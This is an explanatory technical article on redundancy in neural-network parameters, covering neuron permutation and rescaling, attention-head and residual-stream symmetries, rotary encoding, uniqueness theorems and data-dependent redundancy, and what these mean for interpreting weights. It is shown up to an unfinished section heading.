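# Redundancy in neural network parameters and what it means for interpreting weights

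## Parameters, behaviour and the distance between two networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. Training sets the parameters by repeatedly comparing the network's outputs with the desired ones on example data and shifting each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Together, the parameters determine what the network computes, but very different settings can compute the same function, or functions so similar that no user would notice the difference. This is called parameter redundancy. It matters most to researchers who study a network's weights to learn how it works, because some of what they find may make no difference to anything the network does.

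### Neurons, matrices and transformers

The basic unit is the neuron. It takes the outputs (activations) of other neurons, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. In the notation of the online notebook *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023),

$$A_i = \sigma\Big(b_i + \sum_j w_{ij} A_j\Big),$$

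where $A_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight it gives to neuron $j$, $b_i$ is its bias and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. A common choice for $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons come in layers. The weights from one layer to the next form a table, the weight matrix, with a row for each receiving neuron and a column for each sending one.

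Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is the standard account of this architecture for interpretability researchers. Each token's vector from an embedding table is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum at each position. Attention layers and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers alternate, each adding its output to the sum, and a final matrix converts the total into scores for the next token.

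An attention layer moves information between positions. It has several heads that run in parallel, each with four matrices. The query matrix $W_Q$ acts on the vector at the current position, and the key matrix $W_K$ acts on the vectors at the positions the head can draw on. A position gets more weight the better its key matches the query. The value matrix $W_V$ extracts what to carry over from each position, and the output matrix $W_O$ maps the weighted sum of values to a vector that the head adds to the residual stream. An MLP layer processes each position separately, using one matrix to map the position's vector to a wide layer of neurons and a second to map the neurons' activations back to the residual stream.

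In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer so that they could analyse it. It has four layers, a residual stream 768 numbers wide, six attention heads per layer and 3,072 neurons in each MLP. Counting the heads of a layer together, each layer has six weight matrices: query, key, value, output and the two of the MLP. The 24 matrices hold about 28 million weights. The embedding table, which covers 50,277 tokens, brings the total to about 67 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model.

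### One vector, one function

The network's parameter vector, usually written $\theta$, is a single list of all 67 million numbers in any fixed order. It is one point in parameter space, which has 67 million dimensions. Most writers use "one parameter" to mean a single weight or bias, but *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) uses it to mean a whole vector. The architecture, which is the fixed plan of layers, widths and connections, determines how the numbers are divided into matrices. These matrices need not match any division of labour in what the network has learned, and Bushnaq and colleagues start from the observation that the vector has no obvious decomposition into parts.

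Once the architecture is fixed, every parameter vector yields exactly one input-output function $f_\theta$. The rule that assigns each vector its function is called the parameter-function map, a term that *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) traces to Valle-Pérez and colleagues. For a language model, the output $f_\theta(x)$ is the full set of next-token probabilities. A chatbot may still answer the same question differently twice, because a separate program draws each token at random from those probabilities.

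The vectors that the map sends to a given function $f$ form a set, $\{\theta : f_\theta = f\}$, which the same paper calls the neutral space of $f$. The name comes from evolutionary biology, where many genotypes can produce one phenotype. Two vectors in the same neutral space are functionally equivalent, meaning they give the same output on every input. Statisticians would say that the parameters are only partially identified, because even an unlimited record of inputs and outputs can narrow the vector down only to its neutral space.

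Two parameters are enough to see this. Take

$$f(x) = a \cdot b \cdot x,$$

a chain of two neurons with no biases and no nonlinear function. The usual way to say how far apart two parameter vectors lie is the Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance of school geometry extended to any number of dimensions:

$$\|\theta - \theta'\| = \sqrt{\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta'_i)^2}.$$

The points $(a, b) = (1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ are $\sqrt{9^2 + 0.9^2} \approx 9.04$ apart, and both compute $f(x) = x$. The points $(1, 1)$ and $(1.1, 1.1)$ are only about 0.14 apart, roughly 1/64 of that distance, but $(1.1, 1.1)$ computes $f(x) = 1.21x$, so its outputs are 21% larger.

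A short step can also leave the function unchanged. Going from $(1, 1)$ to $(1.1, 0.909)$ is a step of about 0.135, and the product stays at 1 up to rounding. The direction of the step matters, not its length. The neutral space of $f(x) = x$ is the curve $ab = 1$, which has a second branch where both numbers are negative, and a step changes the outputs only if it leaves this curve. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the general version, with matrices in place of $a$ and $b$, as the first in a list of symmetries, which are transformations of the parameters that leave the function unchanged on every input.

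### Measuring a difference in behaviour

If distance between parameters is a poor guide to difference in behaviour, one has to measure the behaviour itself. The plainest way is to run both networks on the same inputs, subtract the outputs, square and average. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, define the distance between two functions $f$ and $g$ like this, as the square root of

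$$\|f - g\|^2 = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,|f(x) - g(x)|^2\,\big] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |f(x_i) - g(x_i)|^2.$$

The expectation is over inputs from a stated data distribution. For the image classifiers studied, a few hundred examples were enough to estimate the distance to within a few percent.

When the outputs are probabilities, researchers more often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For an original distribution $p$ and a changed distribution $q$ over the possible next tokens $v$,

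$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. Suppose the original network gives two tokens 50% each. If the changed network gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.02 nats; if it gives them 99% and 1%, the divergence is about 1.6 nats. Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes the value, so one has to specify which network is the reference. For a whole text, one averages the divergence over positions.

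Either measure can serve to build a behavioural loss, the quantity that Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced for comparing a network with altered copies of itself. Let $\theta^*$ be the original parameter vector and $\mathcal{D}$ a set of $n$ inputs. Then

$$L_B(\theta \mid \theta^*, \mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \|f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta^*}(x)\|^2 .$$

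Their paper uses squared error and suggests that KL divergence is better for a language model. Any measure works if it is never negative and reaches zero only when the outputs match on all of $\mathcal{D}$.

Behavioural loss is easy to confuse with training loss, which compares a network's outputs with the correct answers. If the only training example for $f(x) = abx$ is $x = 1$ with correct answer 2, the parameter vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(3, 1)$ give outputs of 1 and 3. Both miss by 1, so their training losses are equal, but their outputs differ by 2, so the behavioural loss of one relative to the other is 4. If both networks had a squared error of zero, they would both give the correct answer and the behavioural loss between them would also be zero. Language models never reach zero training loss, because text is not fully predictable. Zero behavioural loss on the training inputs guarantees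 equal training loss, but the converse is false. Behavioural loss can also be computed without correct answers, and the original network is at its minimum by definition, even if training stopped early.

The gap also appears outside toy cases. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) reports on classifiers for nine chemistry datasets, retrained on fresh random resamples of the same data. On average, two retrainings differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the dataset, but disagreed about 8% to 22% of test molecules. Resampling accounts for some of this disagreement, but two models trained on the same dataset can also disagree often if the training process involves chance, as *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) points out.

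### Near-identical on what, and how near?

Using behavioural loss requires choosing the inputs and a tolerance. For $f(x) = abx$ with $(1, 1)$ as the original, the loss is $(ab - 1)^2$ times the average of $x^2$. The loss of $(1.1, 1.1)$ is therefore about 0.015 if the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and about 147 if they are spread evenly between −100 and 100. If the only input is $x = 0$, the loss is zero for every pair $(a, b)$. A claim that two networks behave almost identically is therefore incomplete without a specified set of inputs.

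The tolerance is harder, because a number of nats means little by itself. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, treat a vector as a near neighbour of the small language model Pythia 31M if its outputs stay within 0.01 nats of the original on average. They prefer this to a cutoff on the training loss because it constrains behaviour much more strongly. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, provides a way to judge whether 0.01 nats is small, using 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 other language models. For small divergences, the share of positions at which the most probable next token changes grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence, multiplied by a factor that ran from 0.13 to 0.565 depending on the model and the text. At 0.01 nats, that is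 about 1.3% to 5.7% of tokens, which may be negligible for someone studying grammar in general but far too many for someone who needs exact agreement with the original.

Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) call the choice of cutoff an open problem and advise researchers to base it on the question they want to answer. Among other options, they suggest training several networks from different random starting points and using the variation among them as the noise level. This is a sensible default, though the chemistry results suggest that it can set the noise level too high.

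### The two distances in trained networks

In real networks, parameter distance sometimes tracks behaviour better than the example $f(x) = abx$ suggests. Benjamin and colleagues followed an image classifier through training and found a clear positive relation between how far the parameters had moved from their starting point and how far the function had. However, the ratio between the two distances changed during training, and for most of the run, larger parameter changes from one pass through the data to the next went with *smaller* changes in function. They also trained three copies from different random starts, on 5,000 images. The copies started far apart in parameter space and kept diverging, but in function space they started at nearly the same point and at first followed nearly the same path. Benjamin and colleagues take this to show that many parameter settings can represent one function.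 That conclusion is a little strong, since the three functions drifted apart late in training and each network classified only about half of the test images correctly.

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) provides a tighter example. Konda trained fifty transformers from different random seeds to sort elliptic curves, which are objects from number theory, into two classes. On average, two of these networks gave the same answer on 99.2% of test curves. Konda then took weighted averages of each pair's parameter vectors, along the straight line between them. At the worst point on that line, accuracy fell to about 44% on average, which is worse than guessing, so the vectors are not neighbours in any useful sense. The high agreement is partly explained by accuracy, since each network was right about 99% of the time, and with only two possible answers, two such networks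 would have to agree on at least about 98% of cases. Two networks can also agree on the final answer while giving it different probabilities.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how well the two kinds of measure predict forgetting. They trained a small network on two image tasks together, then continued training on only one and measured how much the network forgot of the other. The KL divergence from the original network, measured on inputs from the task still in training, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across runs. The summed size of the weight changes explained 34%, and two more refined measures of weight change explained 58% each. Some networks forgot little despite large weight changes, while others forgot a good deal after small ones. The comparison did not include plain Euclidean distance, and in experiments with a language model KL divergence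 explained 71% of the variation. Still, comparing outputs is a better way to tell whether a network's behaviour has changed than measuring how far its weights have moved.

### What reading the weights is for

The weights are worth studying because testing shows a network's outputs only for the inputs someone has tried. Together with the architecture, the weights contain everything needed to compute the response to any input. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's internals what procedure it carries out. Elhage and colleagues compare it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that such an account could let engineers make precise, predictable changes to a model by editing its parameters, and better foresee how it will perform on inputs unlike those they studied.

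Different weights can produce the same behaviour. Someone who finds $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$ may correctly report that the first neuron amplifies the signal and the second damps it, but this does not explain the function, because the weights $(1, 1)$ give the same function with no amplifying or damping. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* raises the same doubt about real networks. It argues that a particular neuron may respond to a grandmother's face while no single neuron does in an equivalent network, so finding such a neuron is a matter of luck. The argument assumes that weights in real networks can be traded off roughly as freely as $a$ and $b$, and the author acknowledges that nonlinear functions complicate this. The doubt extends to real networks only to the degree that they still allow such trade-offs. In the toy case, a statement about the function must hold at every point of the neutral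 space, so "$ab = 1$" qualifies and "$a = 10$" does not.

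## Changes to the parameters that alter no output on any input

In the toy function $f(x) = abx$, multiplying $a$ by any nonzero constant and dividing $b$ by the same constant leaves the output unchanged. Real networks usually have a nonlinear function or a normalisation step between two multiplications, and later weights can then cancel a change to earlier weights only if that step preserves the change. The exact symmetries therefore depend on the architecture, and one can find them by checking, for each part of the network, which changes to one matrix a neighbouring matrix can undo.

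### Neurons in a hidden layer

A hidden layer with $n$ neurons, together with the matrix after it, computes

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,\sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where $w_i$ holds the incoming weights of neuron $i$, $b_i$ is its bias and $v_i$ holds its outgoing weights. A sum comes out the same whatever the order of its terms. If two neurons swap places and take all their weights with them, the parameter vector changes and the function does not. A layer has $n!$ such orderings. The small transformer that Bushnaq and colleagues trained has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, and 3,072! is a number with more than 9,000 digits.

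Reordering can move the parameters a long way. Let $w$ be the list of all weights into and out of the layer, and $w'$ the same list after a random shuffle of the neurons. Then

$$\|w - w'\|^2 = \|w\|^2 + \|w'\|^2 - 2\,w \cdot w'.$$

A shuffle does not change the length of the list, so the first two terms are equal. If the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero, the last term is close to zero, because a random shuffle leaves only one neuron in place on average. Almost every neuron's weights are therefore multiplied by those of a different neuron, and the products average out. The distance is then about $\sqrt{2}\,\|w\|$. The calculation is the same if $w'$ comes from an unrelated network with weights of the same overall size, so Euclidean distance cannot be used to distinguish a shuffled copy from an unrelated network. Swapping only two of the 3,072 neurons gives a distance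 of about 3.6% of $\|w\|$. Trained weights are not fully independent, so $\sqrt{2}$ is an approximation for them, but the result explains why researchers who compare two trained networks usually try to match up their neurons first.

ReLU neurons can also be rescaled, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $c$. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its activation ten times larger but leaves its contribution to the next layer unchanged. Because $c$ can vary smoothly, each ReLU neuron adds one redundant direction in parameter space, whereas reordering neurons only produces separate points. Older networks often used tanh, which satisfies $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, so reversing the signs of a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Together, sign reversals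 and reordering give a layer of ten tanh neurons $2^{10} \times 10!$, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent settings.

Most language models use smoother functions that allow neither trick. Bushnaq and colleagues used GELU, where doubling the input from 1 to 2 more than doubles the output, from $\mathrm{GELU}(1) \approx 0.84$ to $\mathrm{GELU}(2) \approx 1.95$. Reordering is the only one of the three changes that works in their MLP layers. Many recent models have gated MLP layers, which multiply the input by two matrices separately, pass one of the results through a nonlinear function, and then multiply the two together. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out that the other branch is linear, so one rescaling per neuron becomes possible again.

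Some steps in a network throw away information about their input, so a change to the weights before them can leave the output the same without a compensating change to a second matrix. Zhao and colleagues give two examples. If a weight matrix feeds straight into a normalisation layer, the scale of its weights has no effect, because the layer divides it out. The softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same vector to every row of a language model's final matrix changes every token's score by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. The softmax example fails in models that reuse the embedding table as the final matrix, since the change would also alter what goes into the first layer.

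### The residual stream

Every layer of a transformer reads from the residual stream with one matrix and writes to it with another. Let $U$ be an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection), so that $U^\top U = I$. We can replace each embedding vector $e$ by $Ue$, each matrix $W$ that writes to the stream by $UW$, and each matrix $W$ that reads from it, including the final one, by $WU^\top$. The stream then holds $Ux$ wherever it held $x$ before. A reading matrix computes $WU^\top U x = Wx$, as before, so every head and neuron receives the same numbers and the next-token probabilities are unchanged. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves this as a theorem and calls it computational invariance.

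The proof must also account for the normalisation layers, which act on the stream before each layer reads it. RMSNorm, the type in most recent models, divides the vector by its length, up to a constant. Rotation does not change length, so normalising and rotating can happen in either order. In practice RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, and a rotation would mix the coordinates, so these scales must first be folded into the reading matrices, as *QuaRot* (2024) does. LayerNorm, the older type, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this subtraction singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Only rotations that keep that direction in place are exact symmetries of a LayerNorm model. Ashkboos and colleagues make the other rotations available by rewriting the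 model, moving the subtraction into the writing matrices so that only RMSNorm remains.

To compress a model, they ran sample text through it, found the directions in which the stream varied most, and rotated the stream so that its coordinates ran from most to least variable. Then they deleted the last coordinates, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. The rotation doesn't change the model's output. The deletion does, but it does little harm after the rotation. With 25% slicing, the language model Llama-2 70B kept 96% of its average score on five standard tasks, and 99% after brief retraining. They had first planned to compare this with deleting the rows or columns with the smallest norm, but that baseline was useless. Deleting just a few columns raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from single digits into the thousands.

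Within the original parameter space, the same rotation must apply to the whole residual stream. Ashkboos and colleagues used a different rotation for each block because they found that the signals at different depths were not aligned. To keep the sums consistent, they had to add a matrix to the residual connection, and the original architecture has no such matrix.

Equivalent networks can also stop being equivalent when both are modified in the same way. *QuaRot* applies the rotation before rounding a model's numbers to four bits, because the rotated numbers include fewer extreme values, so rounding them introduces less error. Rounding the rotated network therefore produces a network that computes a different function from the rounded original.

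### Attention heads

A head works out how well the vector $x$ at the current position matches the vector $y$ at an earlier one by taking the dot product of a query and a key:

$$(W_Q x)^\top (W_K y) = x^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, y.$$

No nonlinear function stands between the two matrices. Let $d$ be the head dimension, the number of entries in a query or key, and let $\Lambda$ be any invertible $d \times d$ matrix. Replace $W_Q$ by $\Lambda W_Q$ and $W_K$ by $\Lambda^{-\top} W_K$, where $\Lambda^{-\top}$ is the inverse of the transpose. Then

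$$(\Lambda W_Q)^\top (\Lambda^{-\top} W_K) = W_Q^\top \Lambda^\top \Lambda^{-\top} W_K = W_Q^\top W_K,$$

so every score stays the same. Something similar holds for what the head moves. If the softmax gives position $n$ the weight $\alpha_n$, the head adds $\sum_n \alpha_n W_O W_V x_n$ to the stream. The weighted sum is linear, so one can replace $W_V$ by $MW_V$ and $W_O$ by $W_O M^{-1}$ for any invertible $M$, and $M^{-1}M$ cancels. Each pair of matrices therefore has $d^2$ redundant directions, one for each entry of $\Lambda$ or $M$. Reordering the heads of a layer also changes nothing, since the layer adds up their outputs.

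Papers differ in how much freedom they count in the query and key matrices. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) allows only rotations, because it applies the same matrix to both queries and keys, which preserves their dot product only if that matrix is orthogonal. If the keys are instead transformed by the inverse transpose of the matrix applied to the queries, any invertible matrix preserves the dot product.

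#### Rotary position encoding

This calculation leaves out how a transformer keeps track of word order. The original transformer added a fixed vector for each position to the input, which does not touch the algebra above. Most current language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE). It splits the $d$ entries of each query and key into $d/2$ pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates that point by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed in each plane. The score then depends on the relative position $\tau$ through a rotation matrix $R(\tau)$ in the middle:

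$$x^\top\, W_Q^\top R(\tau) W_K\, y.$$

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, work out what this does to the symmetry. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, derive the same result by a slightly different route, which is easy to follow. Suppose one multiplies $W_Q$ by $\Lambda$ and $W_K$ by some $\Lambda'$. To leave every score unchanged, the two matrices must satisfy

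$$\Lambda^\top R(\tau) \Lambda' = R(\tau) \quad \text{for every } \tau.$$

At $\tau = 0$ there is no rotation, and the condition reduces to $\Lambda' = \Lambda^{-\top}$, as before. Substituting this into the equation for other values of $\tau$ shows that $\Lambda^{-\top}$ must commute with every $R(\tau)$. Since the planes turn at different speeds, a matrix that mixes two planes does not commute with the rotation. Within a single plane, the only linear maps that commute with rotations consist of a rotation combined with a uniform scaling. That leaves an angle and a scale factor for each of the $d/2$ planes, or $d$ numbers in total. For a head dimension of 128, the freedom between query and key falls from 16,384 directions to 128. The value and output matrices have no rotation between them and keep all 16,384.

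Tran and colleagues suggest that this may help explain the popularity of rotary encoding, since a model of the same size has fewer redundant parameters and can represent more functions. This is plausible, but the difference is small compared with the size of a whole model. The loss of freedom still has practical effects. *GaugeQuant* (2026) reports a method that learns good rotations for rounding a model's weights. The method uses the freedom between value and output but not between query and key, because rotary encoding leaves too few rotations there to reduce the extreme values enough.

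#### Heads that share keys

Many models save memory by letting several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, which is called grouped-query attention. If $W_K$ takes the factor $\Lambda^{-\top}$, every query matrix that uses those keys must take the same $\Lambda$, so the heads in a group share this freedom. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) prove in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* that, for attention without rotary encoding, the freedom in each group consists of exactly one arbitrary invertible matrix for the queries and keys and another for the values and outputs. With rotary encoding and a head dimension of 128, a layer with six ordinary heads has $6 \times 16{,}512 = 99{,}072$ redundant directions, while a layer whose six heads form two groups has $2 \times 16{,}512 = 33{,}024$.

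### A count for a small transformer

The transformer of Bushnaq and colleagues has 24 heads in all, with a head dimension of 128, rotary encoding and no shared keys. Its attention layers therefore have

$$24 \times (128 + 16{,}384) = 396{,}288$$

redundant directions, nearly all of them between values and outputs. Counting numbers gives a check on the larger term. The value and output matrices of one head hold $2 \times 128 \times 768 = 196{,}608$ weights. Their product is a $768 \times 768$ matrix of rank 128, and it takes only $128 \times (2 \times 768 - 128) = 180{,}224$ numbers to specify such a matrix. The difference is 16,384, or one weight in twelve.

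The MLP layers add nothing to the count, because GELU rules out rescaling, and reordering neurons gives no continuous directions to move in. The exact symmetries counted so far therefore account for 1.4% of the roughly 28 million non-embedding parameters. Rotating the residual stream could add up to $768 \times 767 / 2 = 294{,}528$ directions, but these rotations also change the embedding table, which is outside the 28 million. Since this model uses the same table for its inputs and its final scores, the full set is available only if the last normalisation layer has no learned scales, as there is no separate matrix to fold them into. Even with all these directions included, the share is around 1% of all 67 million parameters. If a model like this one has much more redundancy than that, the rest must come from another source, such as the limited range of inputs the model receives.

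### Proofs that there are no others

Counting the known symmetries gives only a lower bound on the redundancy. But for several architectures, mathematicians have proved that the known symmetries are the only ones, except in special cases.

The oldest of these results is by Sussmann, from 1992, and covers networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, restates it for a network with one input and one output,

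$$f(x) = d + \sum_{i=1}^{h} a_i \tanh(b_i x + c_i).$$

A network is reducible if some neuron has $a_i = 0$ or $b_i = 0$, or if two neurons have pairs $(b, c)$ that are equal or negatives of each other. Sussmann showed that two irreducible networks compute the same function if and only if reordering neurons and flipping signs turns one into the other. The reducible networks are exactly those that could compute the same function with fewer neurons. They form a set of measure zero, so randomly drawn parameters have zero probability of giving one. Later papers extended the result to deeper networks and many other nonlinear functions, always excluding some set of measure zero.

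For attention, Tran and colleagues assume that all query, key, value and output matrices have full rank, so every head uses all its dimensions, and that no two heads in a layer compute the same scores. If two such layers give the same output on every input, they have the same number of heads, and the changes described above (reordering heads and inserting invertible matrices) turn one into the other. Tran and colleagues take this result for plain attention from a 2025 paper and prove it for attention with rotary encoding. Subtracting one layer from the other gives a layer that contains the heads of both and always outputs zero. They show that heads with different scores cannot cancel each other on all inputs, so every head in one layer must have a partner in the other with the same scores and the same value-output product. Linear algebra then shows that the matrices of partnered heads differ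 only by the inserted invertible matrices.

These theorems cover single attention layers and do not combine into a theorem about a whole transformer. According to Nguyen and Montúfar, they would combine if the function of the whole network determined the function of each part. A transformer with RMSNorm does not meet this condition, because rotating the residual stream changes the function each layer computes but not the function of the whole network. Tran and colleagues know of no work that characterises the symmetries of a deep model across its layers.

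ReLU networks can have hidden symmetries, which are symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling neurons. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) shows that if no layer is narrower than the input, a set of parameters with positive measure has no hidden symmetries. But in every ReLU architecture with a hidden layer, another set of positive measure does have them, so a random draw can land in either set. The simplest example is a neuron in the second hidden layer whose weights and bias are all negative. Its inputs come from ReLUs and are never negative, so it always outputs zero, and small changes to its weights don't affect the network's output. Two neurons in adjacent layers may also never be active on the same input, in which case the weight between them has no effect.

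In experiments with randomly initialised networks, Grigsby and colleagues found that hidden symmetries become more likely with depth and less likely as the layers and the input grow wider together. The dead neuron example suggests why width makes them less likely. With three inputs, the chance that a neuron's random weights and bias are all negative is 1 in 16, and each further input halves it. Where there are no hidden symmetries, outsiders can often recover the weights. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows how to reconstruct a network up to reordering and rescaling.

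Some hidden symmetries involve more than two layers at once. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes networks in which the function of each pair of consecutive layers determines that pair's weights up to the usual changes, but the function of the whole network does not determine the network's weights up to those changes. Checking a network for redundancy two layers at a time would miss these symmetries.

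GELU is not exactly zero on any interval of inputs, so a GELU neuron cannot be dead in the strict sense. Its output can still be so close to zero on all realistic inputs that its weights hardly matter, but this is not an exact symmetry.

### Networks with neurons to spare

Reducible networks have many more equivalents than irreducible ones, whose equivalents are isolated points. If a tanh neuron in a reducible network has outgoing weight $a_i = 0$, its incoming weight and bias can take any values without changing the output. If two neurons have the same incoming weight and bias, only the sum of their outgoing weights, $a_i + a_j$, affects the output, so one weight can increase if the other decreases by the same amount. Farrugia-Roberts proves that a path of straight segments connects any two of a reducible network's equivalents, and that every network on the path computes the same function.

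The construction uses an idle neuron as temporary storage. Moving neuron $i$ into the idle slot $k$ starts with changing the incoming weight and bias of $k$ to match those of $i$, which has no effect because $k$ has outgoing weight zero. The outgoing weight then shifts gradually from $i$ to $k$. The two neurons have the same activation, so their combined contribution stays constant. Now $i$ is idle and its remaining weights can go to zero. Three such moves swap any two neurons. A network with one spare neuron can therefore change continuously into a reordered copy of itself, although the copy may be $\sqrt{2}$ times its norm away. If at least half of the neurons are redundant, a path of at most seven segments is enough.

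Reducible networks have measure zero, but Farrugia-Roberts argues that training does not draw parameters at random and may favour solutions that need fewer neurons than are available. No exact theorem establishes whether it does. Farrugia-Roberts's results cover only networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons, but the assumptions behind the attention theorems can fail in a similar way. For instance, if the value-output product of a head were zero, its query and key matrices could take any values. A trained network is unlikely to meet such a condition exactly, so in practice it matters how close the network comes to meeting it.

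### What a single weight can mean

Suppose a researcher wants to know what a large weight in a query matrix does. Without rotary encoding, a suitable $\Lambda$ can change that weight to almost any other value. Rotary encoding rules out most choices of $\Lambda$, but those that remain can still scale and rotate each rotary plane. The two query weights that connect one coordinate of the residual stream to one rotary plane form a point in that plane, which scaling and rotation can move to any other point except zero. So unless both weights are zero, either can take any value in some equivalent network.

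Yao and colleagues turn this into the rule that any quantity altered by a function-preserving change is a property of the parametrisation and not of the model. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$, which determines how strongly one vector attends to another, passes this test for plain attention because the inserted matrix cancels inside it. With rotary encoding, the quantity to study is the whole family $W_Q^\top R(\tau) W_K$, with one matrix for each relative position. For the head's output, the quantity to study is the product $W_O W_V$, which determines what the head writes to the stream when it attends to a given vector.

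Rotating the residual stream still changes the entries of the products. Under the rotation $U$, $W_O W_V$ becomes $U W_O W_V U^\top$, so a single entry of the product is no more meaningful than a single query weight, at least in a model where the rotation is exact. The rotation does not change the product's singular values, which measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions. It also does not change any comparison with another object in the same stream, such as the scores produced by applying $W_O W_V$ to a particular token's embedding and then applying the final matrix.

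The rule affects methods already in use, such as KeyDiff, which saves memory during text generation by discarding stored keys that point in nearly the same direction as others. The angle between two keys is not invariant, so two networks with identical behaviour could discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues do not dispute that KeyDiff works in practice, but they object to explaining its success by the geometry of the keys. They instead propose a distance between two keys that measures how much the attention scores change, on average over the queries the model actually produces, when one key replaces the other. This distance is the same in all equivalent networks.

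Yao and colleagues accept that the weights training produces are facts about one particular parameter vector, whatever its equivalents look like, but they add that anyone who wants to say more must show that the pattern recurs across training runs. Nguyen and Montúfar's paper gives a reason to expect that some patterns will not. They study training in the limit of infinitely small steps, where certain combinations of weights keep their starting values throughout. For $f(x) = abx$, the combination is $a^2 - b^2$. A run that starts at $(2, 0)$ and learns $f(x) = x$ ends near $(2.06, 0.49)$, and a run that starts at $(0, 2)$ ends near $(0.49, 2.06)$. The data determine the product, and the starting point determines which weight is large. For attention without rotary encoding, the corresponding combination is the matrix $W_Q W_Q^\top - W_K W_K^\top$. Real training takes finite steps, and in a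 language model the combinations were only approximately conserved. For some parts of the network, even this approximate conservation broke down over long runs. To the extent that conservation holds, the relative size of queries and keys is left over from random initialisation.

An MLP's weights generally cannot fully absorb a rotation of its hidden activations, because ReLU, tanh and GELU act on each neuron separately. *GaugeQuant* runs into this obstacle too. Where the completeness theorems apply, any equivalent network of the same architecture contains the same neurons, though their numbering, scale or sign may differ. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* warns against reading meaning into single neurons, but its warning rests on a guess that hidden layers can rotate much as linear ones do. The warning does hold for single coordinates of queries, keys, values and, with RMSNorm, the residual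 stream.

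## Redundancy that exists only on the inputs considered

Suppose a network computes $f(x_1, x_2) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and the two inputs are always equal in the data. Then $f = (w_1 + w_2)\,x_1$ on the data, so the output depends only on the sum of the weights. The parameter vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(101, -99)$ both sum to 2, so they give the same outputs on all the data, although they are about 141 apart. On the input $(1, 0)$, which never occurs in the data, the first gives 1 and the second gives 101.

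No exact symmetry connects these two vectors, because they compute different functions. They are equivalent only relative to a data set. For a data set $\mathcal{D}$, a change from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ is redundant on $\mathcal{D}$ if

$$f_{\theta'}(x) = f_\theta(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{D},$$

which is the same as saying that the behavioural loss on $\mathcal{D}$ is zero. Exact symmetries pass this test on any data set. Other changes may pass on one data set and fail on a larger one.

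Some redundancy of this kind comes only from having too little data. A single data point always leaves two weights with a redundant direction, because one equation cannot determine two unknowns, but a second point usually removes it. The redundancy in the example comes from a regularity in the data, so it remains however many points are added, as long as they all satisfy $x_1 = x_2$.

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) similarly separates symmetries that hold throughout parameter space from those that hold only in some regions of it or only for some data. A dead ReLU neuron can produce either of the last two kinds. The neuron with all-negative weights that Grigsby and colleagues describe outputs zero on every possible input. A neuron with a large negative bias may output zero on all the data but still activate on an unusual input. Its outgoing weights can then take any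 values without changing the network's output on the data, and its incoming weights can vary until some data point activates it.

### Activations that vary together

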